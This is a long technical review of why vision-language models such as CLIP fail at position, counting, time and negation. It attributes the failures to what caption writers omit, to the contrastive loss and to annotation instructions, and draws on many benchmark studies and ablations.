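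The negation curve is particularly hard to extrapolate. A model that ignores "not" scores lower as it gets better at recognising red apples. The nearly flat line could therefore hide two opposite effects, because larger models may recognise attributes better, which lowers their score on this test, while also being slightly more sensitive to negation, which raises it. If a model did start to handle "not" properly, its score would jump from below chance to close to its recognition score, and a smooth curve fitted to models that ignore the word can't predict when that would happen.

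### Why "black" is easier to learn than "before"

Captions seldom mention typical colours either, but models can learn them because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse. Kamath and colleagues contrast this with time, where "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". The first might be an empty pitch and the second a student with a pile of notes, so a model learns little about one from seeing many examples of the other.

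Eleven colours and 500 kinds of object make 5,500 combinations. If colours look alike on different objects, a model can learn the 11 colours and 500 objects separately, 511 things in all, and work out combinations it has never seen named. The words "before" and "after" make only 1,000 combinations with 500 kinds of event, but the model can generalise much less from one event to another, because it has to learn what each looks like beforehand and afterwards. This helps explain why time remains hard for models even when 0.2% of two billion captions, or about four million, mention it.

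The explanation works well for time but is less convincing for position. A cup to the left of a plate and a cat to the left of a dog share an obvious visual property, because the first object is further left in each picture. Position should therefore transfer between objects about as well as colour does, but OpenCLIP is barely above chance on it. Number is somewhere in between, because three cats and three cups differ in detail but share a pattern. The question of shared appearance hardly applies to negation, because "not red" has no typical appearance. A model has to learn how "not" changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

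Contrastive models must therefore do poorly on position for some reason other than composition. The cause could be the small number of examples, ambiguity about whose left is meant, or a training objective that lets a model match pictures to captions without using position words.

### What speakers of other languages mention

English speakers may leave out things that speakers of other languages include. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, using Crossmodal, a dataset of about 3,600 images captioned in many languages under the same instructions. They compared captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, using GPT-4 to put them all into English so that the same software could list the objects, attributes and relations in each one. Native speakers who checked a sample judged that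 the translations preserved over 98% of the important visual information.

On average, three captions in three different languages mentioned 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes than three captions in one language. Any two languages shared only 63.1% of their objects and 39.5% of their relations. Many of the objects missing from the English captions were in the background. Japanese captions included the most objects, relations and attributes, and English captions the fewest, with 1.99 relations per picture in Japanese and 1.54 in English.

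Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned a captioning model on captions from one language at a time, all translated into English. In general, each version best matched new captions from its training language. The model had evidently learned what speakers of that language tend to mention, as well as what the pictures contained.

These differences don't show whether everyone omits position, number, time and negation. Speakers of the seven languages could notice different background objects and still all fail to mention what is absent from an image. The analysis also counts both "a man holding a cup" and "a cup left of a plate" as relations, and the study didn't count negations or mentions of time.

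Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, measured the effect on trained models. They started from 128 million image-caption pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Developers usually filter such data with a model that scores how well each caption matches its image, and because that model works best in English, it keeps mostly English pairs. They translated all the captions into English before filtering, so far more of the non-English pairs were kept. A contrastive model trained on both the original and the translated selections scored 33.6% on ImageNet, compared with 31.6% for the original selection alone. With ten times as much training, the gap grew from 2 to 4.2 percentage points (45.6% against 41.4%).

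Much of the benefit of translating foreign captions probably comes from the new images that get through the filter, rather than from details that English captions omit. In one control experiment, they kept the original selection of images and only replaced the captions with translations. The ImageNet score fell to 30.4%, and they suspect translation errors. Translation helped only when it also changed which images got through the filter.

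Kamath and colleagues ran their four tests on a model from this project and compared it with an OpenCLIP model of the same design trained on LAION's English captions.

| | Position | Number | Time | Negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English captions | 30.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 11.5 |
| With translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 51.5 | 15.5 |

The model with translated captions did worse on three tests and slightly better on negation. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information. That may well be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because the two models differ in much more than language. Nguyen and colleagues used at most 1.28 billion examples in a training run, less than half as many as the shortest runs in the scaling study, and selected their data from a far smaller collection. The number test also favours a model trained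 on LAION, because the test's pictures come from LAION. The gain on negation may not be real progress, since both scores are below chance and a model that ignores "not" scores higher if it is worse at recognising attributes.

A fairer test would compare two models trained on the same pool for the same time, one with translated captions and one without. It would also count the four kinds of information in captions written by native speakers.

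Another study suggests that adding languages doesn't fix negation. Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, translated a four-option negation test into six other languages. The best of three contrastive models, MultiCLIP, averaged 41.2% across all seven languages, where guessing would get 25%. In English it scored 40.6%, hardly better than the 39.3% of the mainly English CLIP. But this study has a similar weakness, because MultiCLIP's developers relied on machine-translated captions. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) warns that such captions carry an English bias. A caption translated into Greek still leaves out what the English writer left out, even if a Greek speaker would have mentioned it.

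### Where newer models stand

By 2024, generative models had nearly solved the position test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 95.4%, and Qwen2-VL came close to the top score with only 7 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the improvement. Kamath and colleagues suggest that better training data might, but the developers haven't published enough about their data to check.

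Researchers have since moved to harder spatial problems, where models still struggle. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how an arrangement will look after a change such as a rotation. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 58.0%, 29.2 percentage points below people. Models with extra training on spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to the 25.9% expected from guessing, so more spatial examples don't automatically produce a general skill. In *Space-X* (2026), GPT-6-sol scored 45.9 on matching objects between different views of a scene. Its score rose to 78.6 when a surrounding program had it assemble the evidence step by step. A gain that large without retraining suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability.

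Some failures on position also seem to arise after the model has recognised the arrangement. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They selected extreme cases in which a model reliably chose correctly between "left" and "right" but switched to a wrong answer such as "behind" when that was added as an option. Adding an irrelevant word like "violin" lowered accuracy much less. In these cases, a simple classifier could still read the true relation from the model's internal state 99.8% of the time. Retraining only the language part of the models, on simple artificial scenes, raised scores on the dataset behind the position test by up to 68 points. The models evidently got the information from the pictures but lacked practice in choosing the right word for it. Captions that seldom say "left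 of" could cause this, as could habits learned from text alone.

Models have become better at counting, but their accuracy depends heavily on the model and the picture. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on photographs with 2 to 10 objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number 92.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 74.4% and Grok 4.5 58.9%. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, no model that answered directly scored above 52%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored highest on those photographs, made no mistakes on 50 artificial pictures with up to 60 dots, so its difficulty with the photographs is more likely to be in picking out crowded objects than in counting itself.

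In *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that no model scored above 60% on counting objects in images, although they had collected questions that models of October 2025 got wrong. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that language models that accept images made smaller counting errors on average than systems built specifically for counting. It attributes this partly to the huge amount of counting data in the language models' training, which would fit the view that the skill depends on having the right examples.

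Recent evidence on time is thinner. *What's the Catch?* (2026) notes that several tests of event order still show large gaps between models and people. *MATEO* (2026) found that models identified "before" more reliably than "after" when working out the order of steps in a task, and suggests that this difference comes from their training data. Most such tests use sequences of pictures or video. *Chronological Blindness* (2026) describes temporal reasoning about still images as largely unmeasured and introduces a 1,000-question test for it.

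Models still handle negation unreliably, and their scores vary widely between tests. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, scored 93.2% in *Explicit Logic Channel for Validation and Enhancement of MLLMs on Zero-Shot Tasks* (2026) when choosing between captions of COCO photographs, some of which contained negations. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports 65.1% for the same model on negated questions about pictures. Adding an outline of the question and one sentence of advice on answering such questions raised that score to 79.1% without retraining.

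Captions can't be the only cause, because models make the same mistake without pictures. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?". GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. Otherwise they repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". Both models did better on questions about pictures than on most of the text-only ones. Still, people rarely have a reason to ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so such questions are probably rare in ordinary text for much the same reason that captions of cats and dogs don't mention parrots.

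## Negation in CLIP: is the data or the training objective at fault?

If someone uses CLIP to search a photo collection for "a garden with no dog", it may well return pictures of dogs. One explanation is that captions so rarely mention what is absent that the model never learned what "no" means. Another is that CLIP's training objective, matching each picture with its own caption, rewards it little for using the word even when a caption includes it. Several experiments that changed the captions, the objective, or both suggest that a lack of negated captions is enough to cause the failure, and that the objective makes the remaining errors harder to remove.

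### Searching for what isn't there

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a test with about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical scans. For each picture, they identified objects that were present and others that were absent but common in such scenes. A language model then turned these into natural-sounding sentences.

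In one task, the model searches for a picture using its ordinary caption plus a negation, such as "There is no dog in the image", and succeeds if the picture is among its top five results. On COCO, OpenAI's CLIP succeeded for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop is modest, but a model that ignores the negation can often still find the picture, because the query contains the original caption. Alhamoud and colleagues also generated 10,000 pairs of images, one with a given object and one without it. On these pairs, a CLIP variant called NegCLIP scored 23 percentage points lower when the captions included negation.

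In the other task, the model picks one of four captions, which may affirm an object, deny one, or do both, as in "This image includes a sofa but not a cat". Most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP got 82% right when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was a denial. As in Kamath and colleagues' negation test, the model seems to ignore "not", so it will choose "This image does not include a cat" for a picture that has a cat in it.

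Increasing CLIP from 86 million to 632 million parameters didn't improve its handling of negation. The difference between sentences with and without negation also isn't especially hard to learn from text. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the representations of both kinds of sentence, CLIP's overlapped, while those of a text-only sentence model separated cleanly.

### The contrastive loss, step by step

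Contrastive training works on a batch of N picture–caption pairs at a time.

1. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The model scales every list to length one.
2. The model scores every picture against every caption. The score Sᵢⱼ is the dot product of picture i and caption j, divided by a "temperature" that sets how much small differences count.
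3. For each picture, the scores become probabilities over the N captions. The probability of the correct one is pᵢ = exp(Sᵢᵢ) / (exp(Sᵢ₁) + … + exp(Sᵢₙ)).
4. The loss for that picture is −log pᵢ, which is zero if the model is certain of the right caption.
5. The model does the same in the other direction, choosing a picture for each caption. Training averages all these losses and adjusts both encoders to reduce the result.

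The gradient of the loss pushes each wrong caption's score down with a strength equal to the probability that the model currently gives that caption, so a wrong caption whose probability is already near zero has almost no effect on training.

### Fifteen bits

Picking one caption from a batch of 32,768 pairs takes 15 bits, or 15 yes-or-no questions that each halve the options, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

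Suppose one picture in a batch of 32,768 shows an empty bench, with the caption "a garden bench with no dog". Identifying that caption within the batch takes 15 bits of information. If one caption in 128 mentions a garden, "garden" supplies 7 bits and leaves 256 captions. If only one of those mentions a bench, "bench" supplies the other 8. The two nouns are then enough to identify the caption, and "no" adds no further information. The same would be true of "left of" in a caption that names a cup and a plate, if no other caption in the batch mentions both.

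For example, suppose the nouns give the right caption a score 20 higher than any other. The other 32,767 captions then have a combined probability of about 32,767 × e⁻²⁰ = 0.00007. Learning what "no" means could reduce the loss on this picture by at most 0.0001 bits.

If the batch also contains a picture of the same bench with a dog on it, captioned "a garden bench with a dog", a model that ignores "no" gives both captions the same score. Its loss for the first picture is one bit, and the push on the wrong caption is 0.5, more than 7,000 times the previous push from all the wrong captions combined. Understanding "no" would now lower the loss substantially, but only because the near-identical pair is in the same batch.

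Such pairs are rare. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 10 million web captions and found 333 that mention a man and a newspaper. Only 6 of those also contain "real" or "statue", which would distinguish a man reading on a bench from a bronze statue of one. At that rate, about one in 5,000 random batches of 32,768 captions would contain two captions like those 6.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves a similar result for pairs of captions like "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog". If other captions are easy to rule out, using more than the set of words in a caption gains a model at most about one bit multiplied by the rate at which such swapped counterparts occur. The proof covers a simplified loss with one wrong caption at a time, and it concerns swapped attributes, not negation. With unlimited capacity, the best possible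 contrastive model would still learn the difference between such captions, but training offers very little reward for doing so.

The rate in this bound depends on the captions, so the data and the training objective aren't fully independent explanations. The same loss could reward a model for taking "no" into account on one dataset but not on another.

### Word order and hard negatives

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) makes the best-known case against the training objective. A bag of words records which words a sentence contains but not their order. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (Kwon, Min and Sohn, 2025) recounts that models given a picture of a horse eating grass often prefer "the grass is eating the horse".

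Yuksekgonul and colleagues' remedy, NegCLIP, adds hard negatives, which are wrong captions made by swapping words in correct ones. These join the other wrong captions in the sum in step 3, so every batch contains near-identical captions that the model can't tell apart by their nouns alone. According to Kwon and colleagues, NegCLIP improved on CLIP by 23.4% on ARO, the benchmark from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' paper.

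Part of ARO has a serious weakness, though. Some of its wrong captions are ungrammatical shuffles, which, as Lo notes, a model can reject without looking at the picture. Hsieh and colleagues (2023) created SugarCrepe to fix this, using wrong captions that are fluent and sensible. NegCLIP still did better than CLIP, at least when the wrong caption swaps two parts of the right one. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) reports 76.5% for NegCLIP on these swaps and 62.7% for CLIP.

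Even when the wrong captions are fluent, a model can learn to spot signs of editing instead of comparing meanings. SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe, adds a second correct caption in different words, and the model must rank both above the wrong one. DAC-LLM, another model trained with hard negatives, scored 89.4% on SugarCrepe's replaced words, compared with 80.0% for CLIP, but 53.7% on the corresponding part of SugarCrepe++, compared with 69.5% for CLIP. Some of the gains credited to a better objective therefore come from recognising a particular kind of wrong caption.

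### Adding negation and keeping the loss

The data explanation is based on the rarity of genuine negation in web captions. Kamath and colleagues estimate that it appears in about one in a thousand LAION captions. Alhamoud and colleagues tested the explanation by rewriting captions for CC12M, a set of about 10 million web pictures. A language model listed objects that could plausibly have been in each picture, an object detector checked that they were absent, and the language model then added their absence to the caption. This produced about 30 million captions with negation.

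They then fine-tuned CLIP in three ways. The first two runs used the same contrastive loss and image source, but one used the original captions and the other used the negated captions. The third run added multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong captions, and a second loss that trained the model to pick the right one. These are the results on COCO.

| Fine-tuning | Search, original captions | Search, negated captions | Multiple choice |
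| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions, contrastive loss | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions, contrastive loss | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and questions, both losses | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where changing the captions raised the multiple-choice score by 12.6 points and cut the gap between the two kinds of search from 4.3 points to 0.7. The improvement in search over the original CLIP is less informative, because fine-tuning on ordinary captions already produced most of it.

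An ordinary contrastive loss barely rewards understanding negation, but it still taught it, probably because so many captions were negated. When most captions mention something absent, a model that treats "no dog" as "dog" keeps pulling captions towards the wrong pictures, which raises the loss even without a perfectly matched pair in the batch.

The last row changes both the captions and the loss, so we can't tell from it how much the second loss contributed by itself. That loss also trains the model on the format of the test, and the training and test sentences both came from Llama 3.1. Some of the gain in the last two rows may therefore be familiarity with the format or style. The extra multiple-choice accuracy also came with worse performance at search.

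Including negation in the training captions isn't enough if the captions are too uniform. An earlier model, ConCLIP, was trained on templated negations with a modified loss. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it separated negated captions from affirmative ones but barely distinguished what was being negated, giving "no dog" and "no cat" nearly the same representation.

### Changing the loss on the same pictures

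Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, places two unrelated pictures side by side and joins their captions. It makes a hard negative by swapping a word from one caption with a word from the other. It also uses several correct captions for each joined picture and trains only the text encoder. The table shows the scores as Peleg and colleagues added parts of the method. Every version used the same set of about a million LAION pictures with new machine-written captions.

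| Training | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 62.7 | 45.7 |
| Joined pictures, one caption, contrastive loss | 68.2 | 49.3 |
| With a hard negative | 73.2 | 53.7 |
| With three more correct captions | 70.9 | 59.0 |
| Full method | 73.7 | 61.1 |

Adding the hard negative, an incorrect caption, to the loss raised the two scores by 5.0 and 4.4 points. Adding more correct captions then raised SugarCrepe++ by another 5.3 points but lowered SugarCrepe slightly. On SugarCrepe++, the stricter test, the extra correct captions helped at least as much as the incorrect one.

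CLIC's word swaps normally exclude particles, such as "not", and determiners, such as "no", so it isn't a test of negation. A model trained this way has to detect that "horse" and "cat" have changed places, but the loss doesn't specifically reward detecting "not".

READ, a method by Kwon and colleagues, trains the text encoder on two additional tasks. The encoder's representation of a caption must contain enough information for a separate, frozen language model to reconstruct another caption of the same picture, and paraphrases must get similar representations. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 100,000 COCO samples and averaged the scores over five benchmarks. CLIP scored 52.0 before fine-tuning, 57.0 after fine-tuning with the ordinary contrastive loss, and 58.2 with READ added. NegCLIP's hard negatives helped more than READ, raising the score to 61.5, or 62.5 when the two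 were combined.

The first five points came from COCO data without any change to the loss. Some of that gain may not reflect better understanding, since SugarCrepe's pictures and captions also come from COCO. The gain from READ can't be credited to the loss alone, because its new tasks also add alternative captions and machine-written paraphrases. Hard negatives are extra captions too, so adding them to the loss also adds data.

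### More words, same loss

SuperCLIP keeps the contrastive loss and also trains the image encoder to predict which words are in the caption, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Zhao and colleagues trained it and an ordinary CLIP from scratch on the same web data, then repeated the comparison with longer machine-written captions. The scores show how often the smaller models ranked the right COCO picture first for a caption.

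| Training captions | CLIP | SuperCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short web captions | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Long machine-written captions | 23.6 | 30.6 |
| Both | 32.7 | 34.1 |

With the contrastive loss alone, replacing short captions with longer, more detailed ones made the model worse by 5.4 points. COCO's captions are short, which puts a model trained only on long ones at a disadvantage. The word-prediction task added 2.3 points with short captions but 7.0 with long ones. The effect of changing the loss therefore depended on the captions, and vice versa. In the last row, CLIP was trained on a mixture of short and long captions, while SuperCLIP used the short ones for matching and the long ones for predicting words.

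SuperCLIP is unlikely to fix negation, because its extra task uses every word in a caption but ignores their order. For the caption "a garden bench with no dog", the task trains the image encoder to predict "dog" from a picture without a dog.

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found another reason why longer captions can help less than expected. Long captions usually begin with a sentence that summarises the picture, followed by details. The researchers tested Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on such captions, by changing only the text of the search queries. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its score by 9.7%, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1%. The 15-bit argument predicts this. If the opening sentence already identifies the picture, using the later ones does little to lower the training loss, so a "no dog" in the fifth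 sentence will go largely unused.

As a remedy, Lavoie and colleagues removed the summary from the training captions, picked sentences at random from the rest, and added blank padding at the start so that the words appeared in later positions. They otherwise followed Long-CLIP's training method. They report that these changes improved search with both long and short captions and made the model less sensitive to sentence order. The pictures and the contrastive objective stayed the same, but without the summary, the model had to use the details to tell pictures apart.

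### Could the architecture be the obstacle?

A third possibility is that CLIP's design rules out a good solution, whatever the data and loss. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a single list of numbers before comparing them, and *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the space of these lists can't meet all the requirements at once. Lo replies that the requirements are compatible when suitably stated, so the design alone doesn't make failure inevitable.

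CLIP's representations also contain information that its scores don't reflect. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that simple classifiers could identify which attribute belonged to which object from CLIP's text representations with over 80% accuracy, even for scenes with many objects. The information seems to get lost when CLIP compares text with pictures, and recovering it has proved difficult. *BindCLIP* (2026) leaves CLIP's features unchanged and trains a new way of scoring them, which raised accuracy only from 57.7% to 60.3% on ARO and from 78.4% to 79.2% on SugarCrepe. These studies concern attributes and relations, so the results might differ for "no".

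### When either cause is enough

If CLIP can fail at negation either because its training captions rarely contain it or because its loss doesn't penalize ignoring it, fixing only one of these problems may not help. A failed fix therefore wouldn't show that the problem it addressed was harmless.

A stricter loss evidently doesn't teach a model about a word that rarely appears in its training data. NegCLIP, for example, has a stricter loss than CLIP, but its hard negatives come from swapping nouns, adjectives and other phrases in COCO captions, which hardly ever contain negation. It scored 28.6% on NegBench's COCO multiple-choice questions, worse than CLIP's 39.2%. Fine-tuning it on the negated captions with an ordinary contrastive loss raised its score to 40.4%, while fine-tuning on the original CC12M captions left it at 28.9%.

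CLIP improved when it was trained on negated captions with its original loss, so the loss doesn't completely prevent it from learning negation. But those captions were full of negation, and the result doesn't show whether CLIP would learn anything with the same loss if negation rose from one caption in a thousand to, say, one in fifty. Even with so much negation in the captions, the model got more than half of the multiple-choice questions wrong.

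Replacing the contrastive loss doesn't fix the problem either. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions containing negation, and the models did much worse than on the original questions. As model size increased, scores first fell and then rose. Generative models learn by predicting words, so the 15-bit argument can't directly explain their failures.

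If the argument is right, adding "no dog" to a caption that already identifies its picture should help a contrastive model much less than captioning two nearly identical pictures, one with a dog and one without, and putting both in the same batch.

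## Asking annotators for what they omit: caption instructions from COCO to PixMo

Developers who want captions that mention position, number, time or absence can ask annotators to include them. Instructions partly replace a listener's questions as a guide to what is worth saying. People supply the missing information when asked for it specifically, but much less reliably otherwise. Researchers have only partly tested whether the resulting captions make better models.

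### COCO's seven rules

In *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues describe how crowd workers wrote more than a million captions for COCO's photographs. The workers had to follow seven rules:

- Cover everything important in the scene.
- Leave out unimportant details.
- Don't describe what may have happened earlier or may happen later.
- Don't describe what a person might say.
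- Don't give people names.
- Don't begin with "There is".
- Write at least eight words.

The first two rules let writers judge what matters, and reporting bias comes from that judgement. The rule about past and future is reasonable, since a writer who sees one photograph can only guess what happened next. But it removes most of the captions that could teach a model "before" and "after". *STAIR Captions* (2017), which collected 820,310 Japanese captions for the same photographs, had a similar rule that captions should describe only what is happening in the picture and what it shows.

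Without a list of what each photograph contains, Chen and colleagues also estimated how often writers mention something that is there. Suppose a share q of the photographs contain an elephant, and each writer mentions it with probability p when it is there and never when it isn't. One caption mentions an elephant with probability qp, and two captions of the same photograph both do with probability qp². Dividing the second by the first gives p, so the chance that another writer mentions the elephant when one writer does is an estimate of the mention rate. The rate was high for elephants and low for words like "bright".

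The calculation assumes that p is the same for every photograph of an elephant. Suppose instead that writers always mention the bicycle in half of the bicycle photographs and never mention it in the other half. Any two writers then agree perfectly, and the estimate is 100%, twice the true rate.

### A minute of speech

PixMo is the training data that the Allen Institute for AI collected for its Molmo models. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that asking annotators to write very detailed captions works badly, because people concentrate on a few conspicuous things, typing long paragraphs is slow, and some may paste in text from a commercial model. Annotators instead talked about each picture for at least 60 seconds, and later for at least 90. The recordings also showed that a person had described the picture. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language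 model tidied the transcripts or merged several into one caption.

PixMo's captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO. Even at one minute per image, the spoken descriptions recorded for PixMo's 712,000 images would last nearly 12,000 hours. Doing the same for LAION's two billion images would take about 33 million hours.

Annotators also had seven questions to answer as they spoke, covering the first impression, the objects and how many there are, any text, the objects' positions, subtle details, the background, and style and colour. In the rational speech act model, speaking reduces the effort of each extra word, and the questions change what the speaker thinks the listener wants to know. The questions cover number and position but not time or absence.

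### What Molmo's ablations compare

Deitke and colleagues ran several ablations on the captions, using a version of Molmo with 7 billion parameters. Each was a training run that changed or removed one component to see how much it mattered.

| PixMo captions used | Caption score | Average of 11 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 74.9 |
| 89,000 pictures | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| 178,000 pictures | 51.6 | 76.3 |
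| 712,000 pictures | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| 712,000 pictures, raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| 712,000 pictures, tidied captions only | 53.0 | 76.5 |

The PixMo captions raised the model's benchmark scores by only two points, but people noticed a larger difference. When they compared answers from the full model and a version without the captions, they preferred the latter in only 35% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Captions that GPT-4o wrote for the same pictures worked about as well as the human ones.

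None of these runs compares speech with typing or removes the seven questions, so they don't show which part of the method mattered. The caption score measures how well a model's statements match those of people who described the test pictures aloud under a similar procedure, so a model gains nothing by mentioning something that all of those people left out. None of the 11 benchmarks is mainly about time or negation.

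One ablation may be more relevant to omission. During training, the model usually received a hint of the caption's approximate length. Without this hint, the caption score fell from 54.1 to 53.0 and the benchmark average from 76.9 to 76.2. Perhaps the hint helps because the model can predict some omissions from the caption's length, which makes it less likely to learn to ignore backgrounds in general. Deitke and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

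Another run replaced Molmo's CLIP image encoder, which was trained on images with web captions, with one trained on images alone. The benchmark average fell only to 75.6, so most of what Molmo needs from its encoder evidently doesn't depend on what caption writers chose to mention.

### One hundred photographs, four sets of instructions

COCO and PixMo differ in their pictures as well as their instructions, so comparing the two datasets can't isolate the effect of the wording. To control for the pictures, Kamath and colleagues picked 100 COCO photographs at random and had crowd workers caption them under one of four sets of instructions: COCO's, LLaVA-1.5's, PixMo's, and a set of their own that explicitly asked for position, number, negation and time. All the workers typed their captions, including those given PixMo's questions. They had to write at least eight words and could write more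 if needed.

The researchers then read the captions and counted those that actually gave each kind of information. Each set had 100 captions, so the counts are also percentages.

| Information in the caption | COCO's wording | LLaVA-1.5's wording | PixMo's wording | All four by name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
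| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Negation rose from 2% to 52% and time from 2% to 44%, far more than chance could produce. COCO's rule against past and future can't be the main reason time is normally so rare, because PixMo's questions contain no such rule and just one of the 100 captions written in response to them mentioned time. Kamath and colleagues also argue that asking for these things wouldn't have helped if they were hard to put into a caption, so people can express them but usually choose not to.

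The results for position and number are less clear. Mentions of position rose from 8% to 14% under the new instructions, but this could easily be chance, and PixMo's wording did better. Annotators who have to cover four things may say less about each.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking annotators for one kind of information doesn't lead them to include the others. The figures for time support this, but annotators given PixMo's wording wrote 12 negations without being asked for any. The question about subtle details might have prompted some of them, or a few workers might have tended to write "not".

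### Longer captions

Length alone might have the same effect, because a writer who runs out of obvious things to say has to move on to less obvious ones. Kamath and colleagues tested this by collecting captions for 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions plus a 50-word minimum. Ten of the 50 captions (20%) gave a position and 25 (50%) gave a number, a little over twice the rates for the short captions. None used negation or mentioned time.

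The result for negation is informative, although a true rate of up to about 6% could plausibly produce zero in 50. The result for time is less informative because the writers were still given COCO's rule against describing the past or future. A fairer test would have dropped that rule.

Requiring more words can also lead annotators to add details of doubtful value. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), which compares English, Dutch and German captions, suggests that workers sometimes mention skin colour because the picture is dull and they fear that an overly general description will be rejected.

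Many recent datasets nevertheless rely on long descriptions. *DOCCI* (2024) has 14,847 human descriptions that average 136 words and put the important information first. But Lavoie and colleagues found that a contrastive model trained on long captions relied heavily on the opening sentence. Details that people seldom mention would therefore come in the part of the description that such a model uses least.

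*DenseAnnotate* (Lin, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2025) extended spoken captions to 20 languages and to three-dimensional scenes, with guiding questions and a 60-second minimum for each picture or scene. It cites earlier work in which speaking was 40% faster than typing. *CAPEval* (2026), a captioning test with 300 images, requires annotators to describe everything present under five headings, from the main subjects to photographic style, and bars speculation. Those rules should produce thorough captions, but they leave little room for what is absent or about to happen. The captions in *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) average 770 words, but three models drafted them and people then corrected them, so the initial selection of what to mention came from models.

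Molmo's successor gets information about time from video, a better source. For *Molmo2* (2026), Clark, Zhang and colleagues had people describe 104,000 videos aloud, first in short clips and then as a whole, with preset questions about how objects and events change. The annotators could see what happened next, so they didn't have to guess.

But even with guiding questions, these speakers left a lot of static detail out of their long descriptions. The researchers therefore had the first Molmo caption individual frames and used a language model to merge those captions with the transcripts. A model trained on the human transcripts alone covered 13.3% of the statements in the reference captions, compared with 25.4% for one trained on the merged text. The transcript-only model's statements were more often correct, at 66.7% against 59.5%. The merged captions were also longer, which may explain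 some of the gap in coverage.

### Training on more numbers

Testing whether better instructions lead to better models would require collecting a large set of captions with those instructions and training on it, which Kamath and colleagues say was beyond their resources. They approximated this by training LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as their instructions had produced. To reach that share, they mixed LLaVA's own data with 9,000 examples from TallyQA, an existing set of counting questions about pictures.

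| Extra training | Share about counting | Score on the number test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.8% |
| 26,000 ordinary LLaVA examples | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| 26,000 examples, including TallyQA | 39.0% | 54.4% |

The test has 507 questions, so the advantage over ordinary data is about 19 correct answers. The original model scores 48.9% in the same paper's main results, a discrepancy as large as the gain from ordinary data. The improvement from TallyQA is therefore probably real but small, and the model remained far below the human score of 100%.

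This tests the remedy only indirectly, because none of the added examples were newly elicited captions. The added examples were probably also better for learning to count than new captions would have been, since the researchers took 1,000 for each number from 2 to 10, whereas most of the numbers in the captions they collected were "two". TallyQA also has the same format as the test, a question with a number for an answer, so some of the gain may come from practice with that format. The experiment covers only counting. For negation, the closest evidence is the fine-tuning by Alhamoud and colleagues, which used machine-written captions.

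### Which absences to name

Instructions help only with omissions that the designer already knows about. Kamath and colleagues took their four kinds of omission from theories of language, then checked the captions for them. If there were a fifth kind that no theory predicts, the instructions would not cover it either. Kamath and colleagues suggest automating the search for such gaps as future work.

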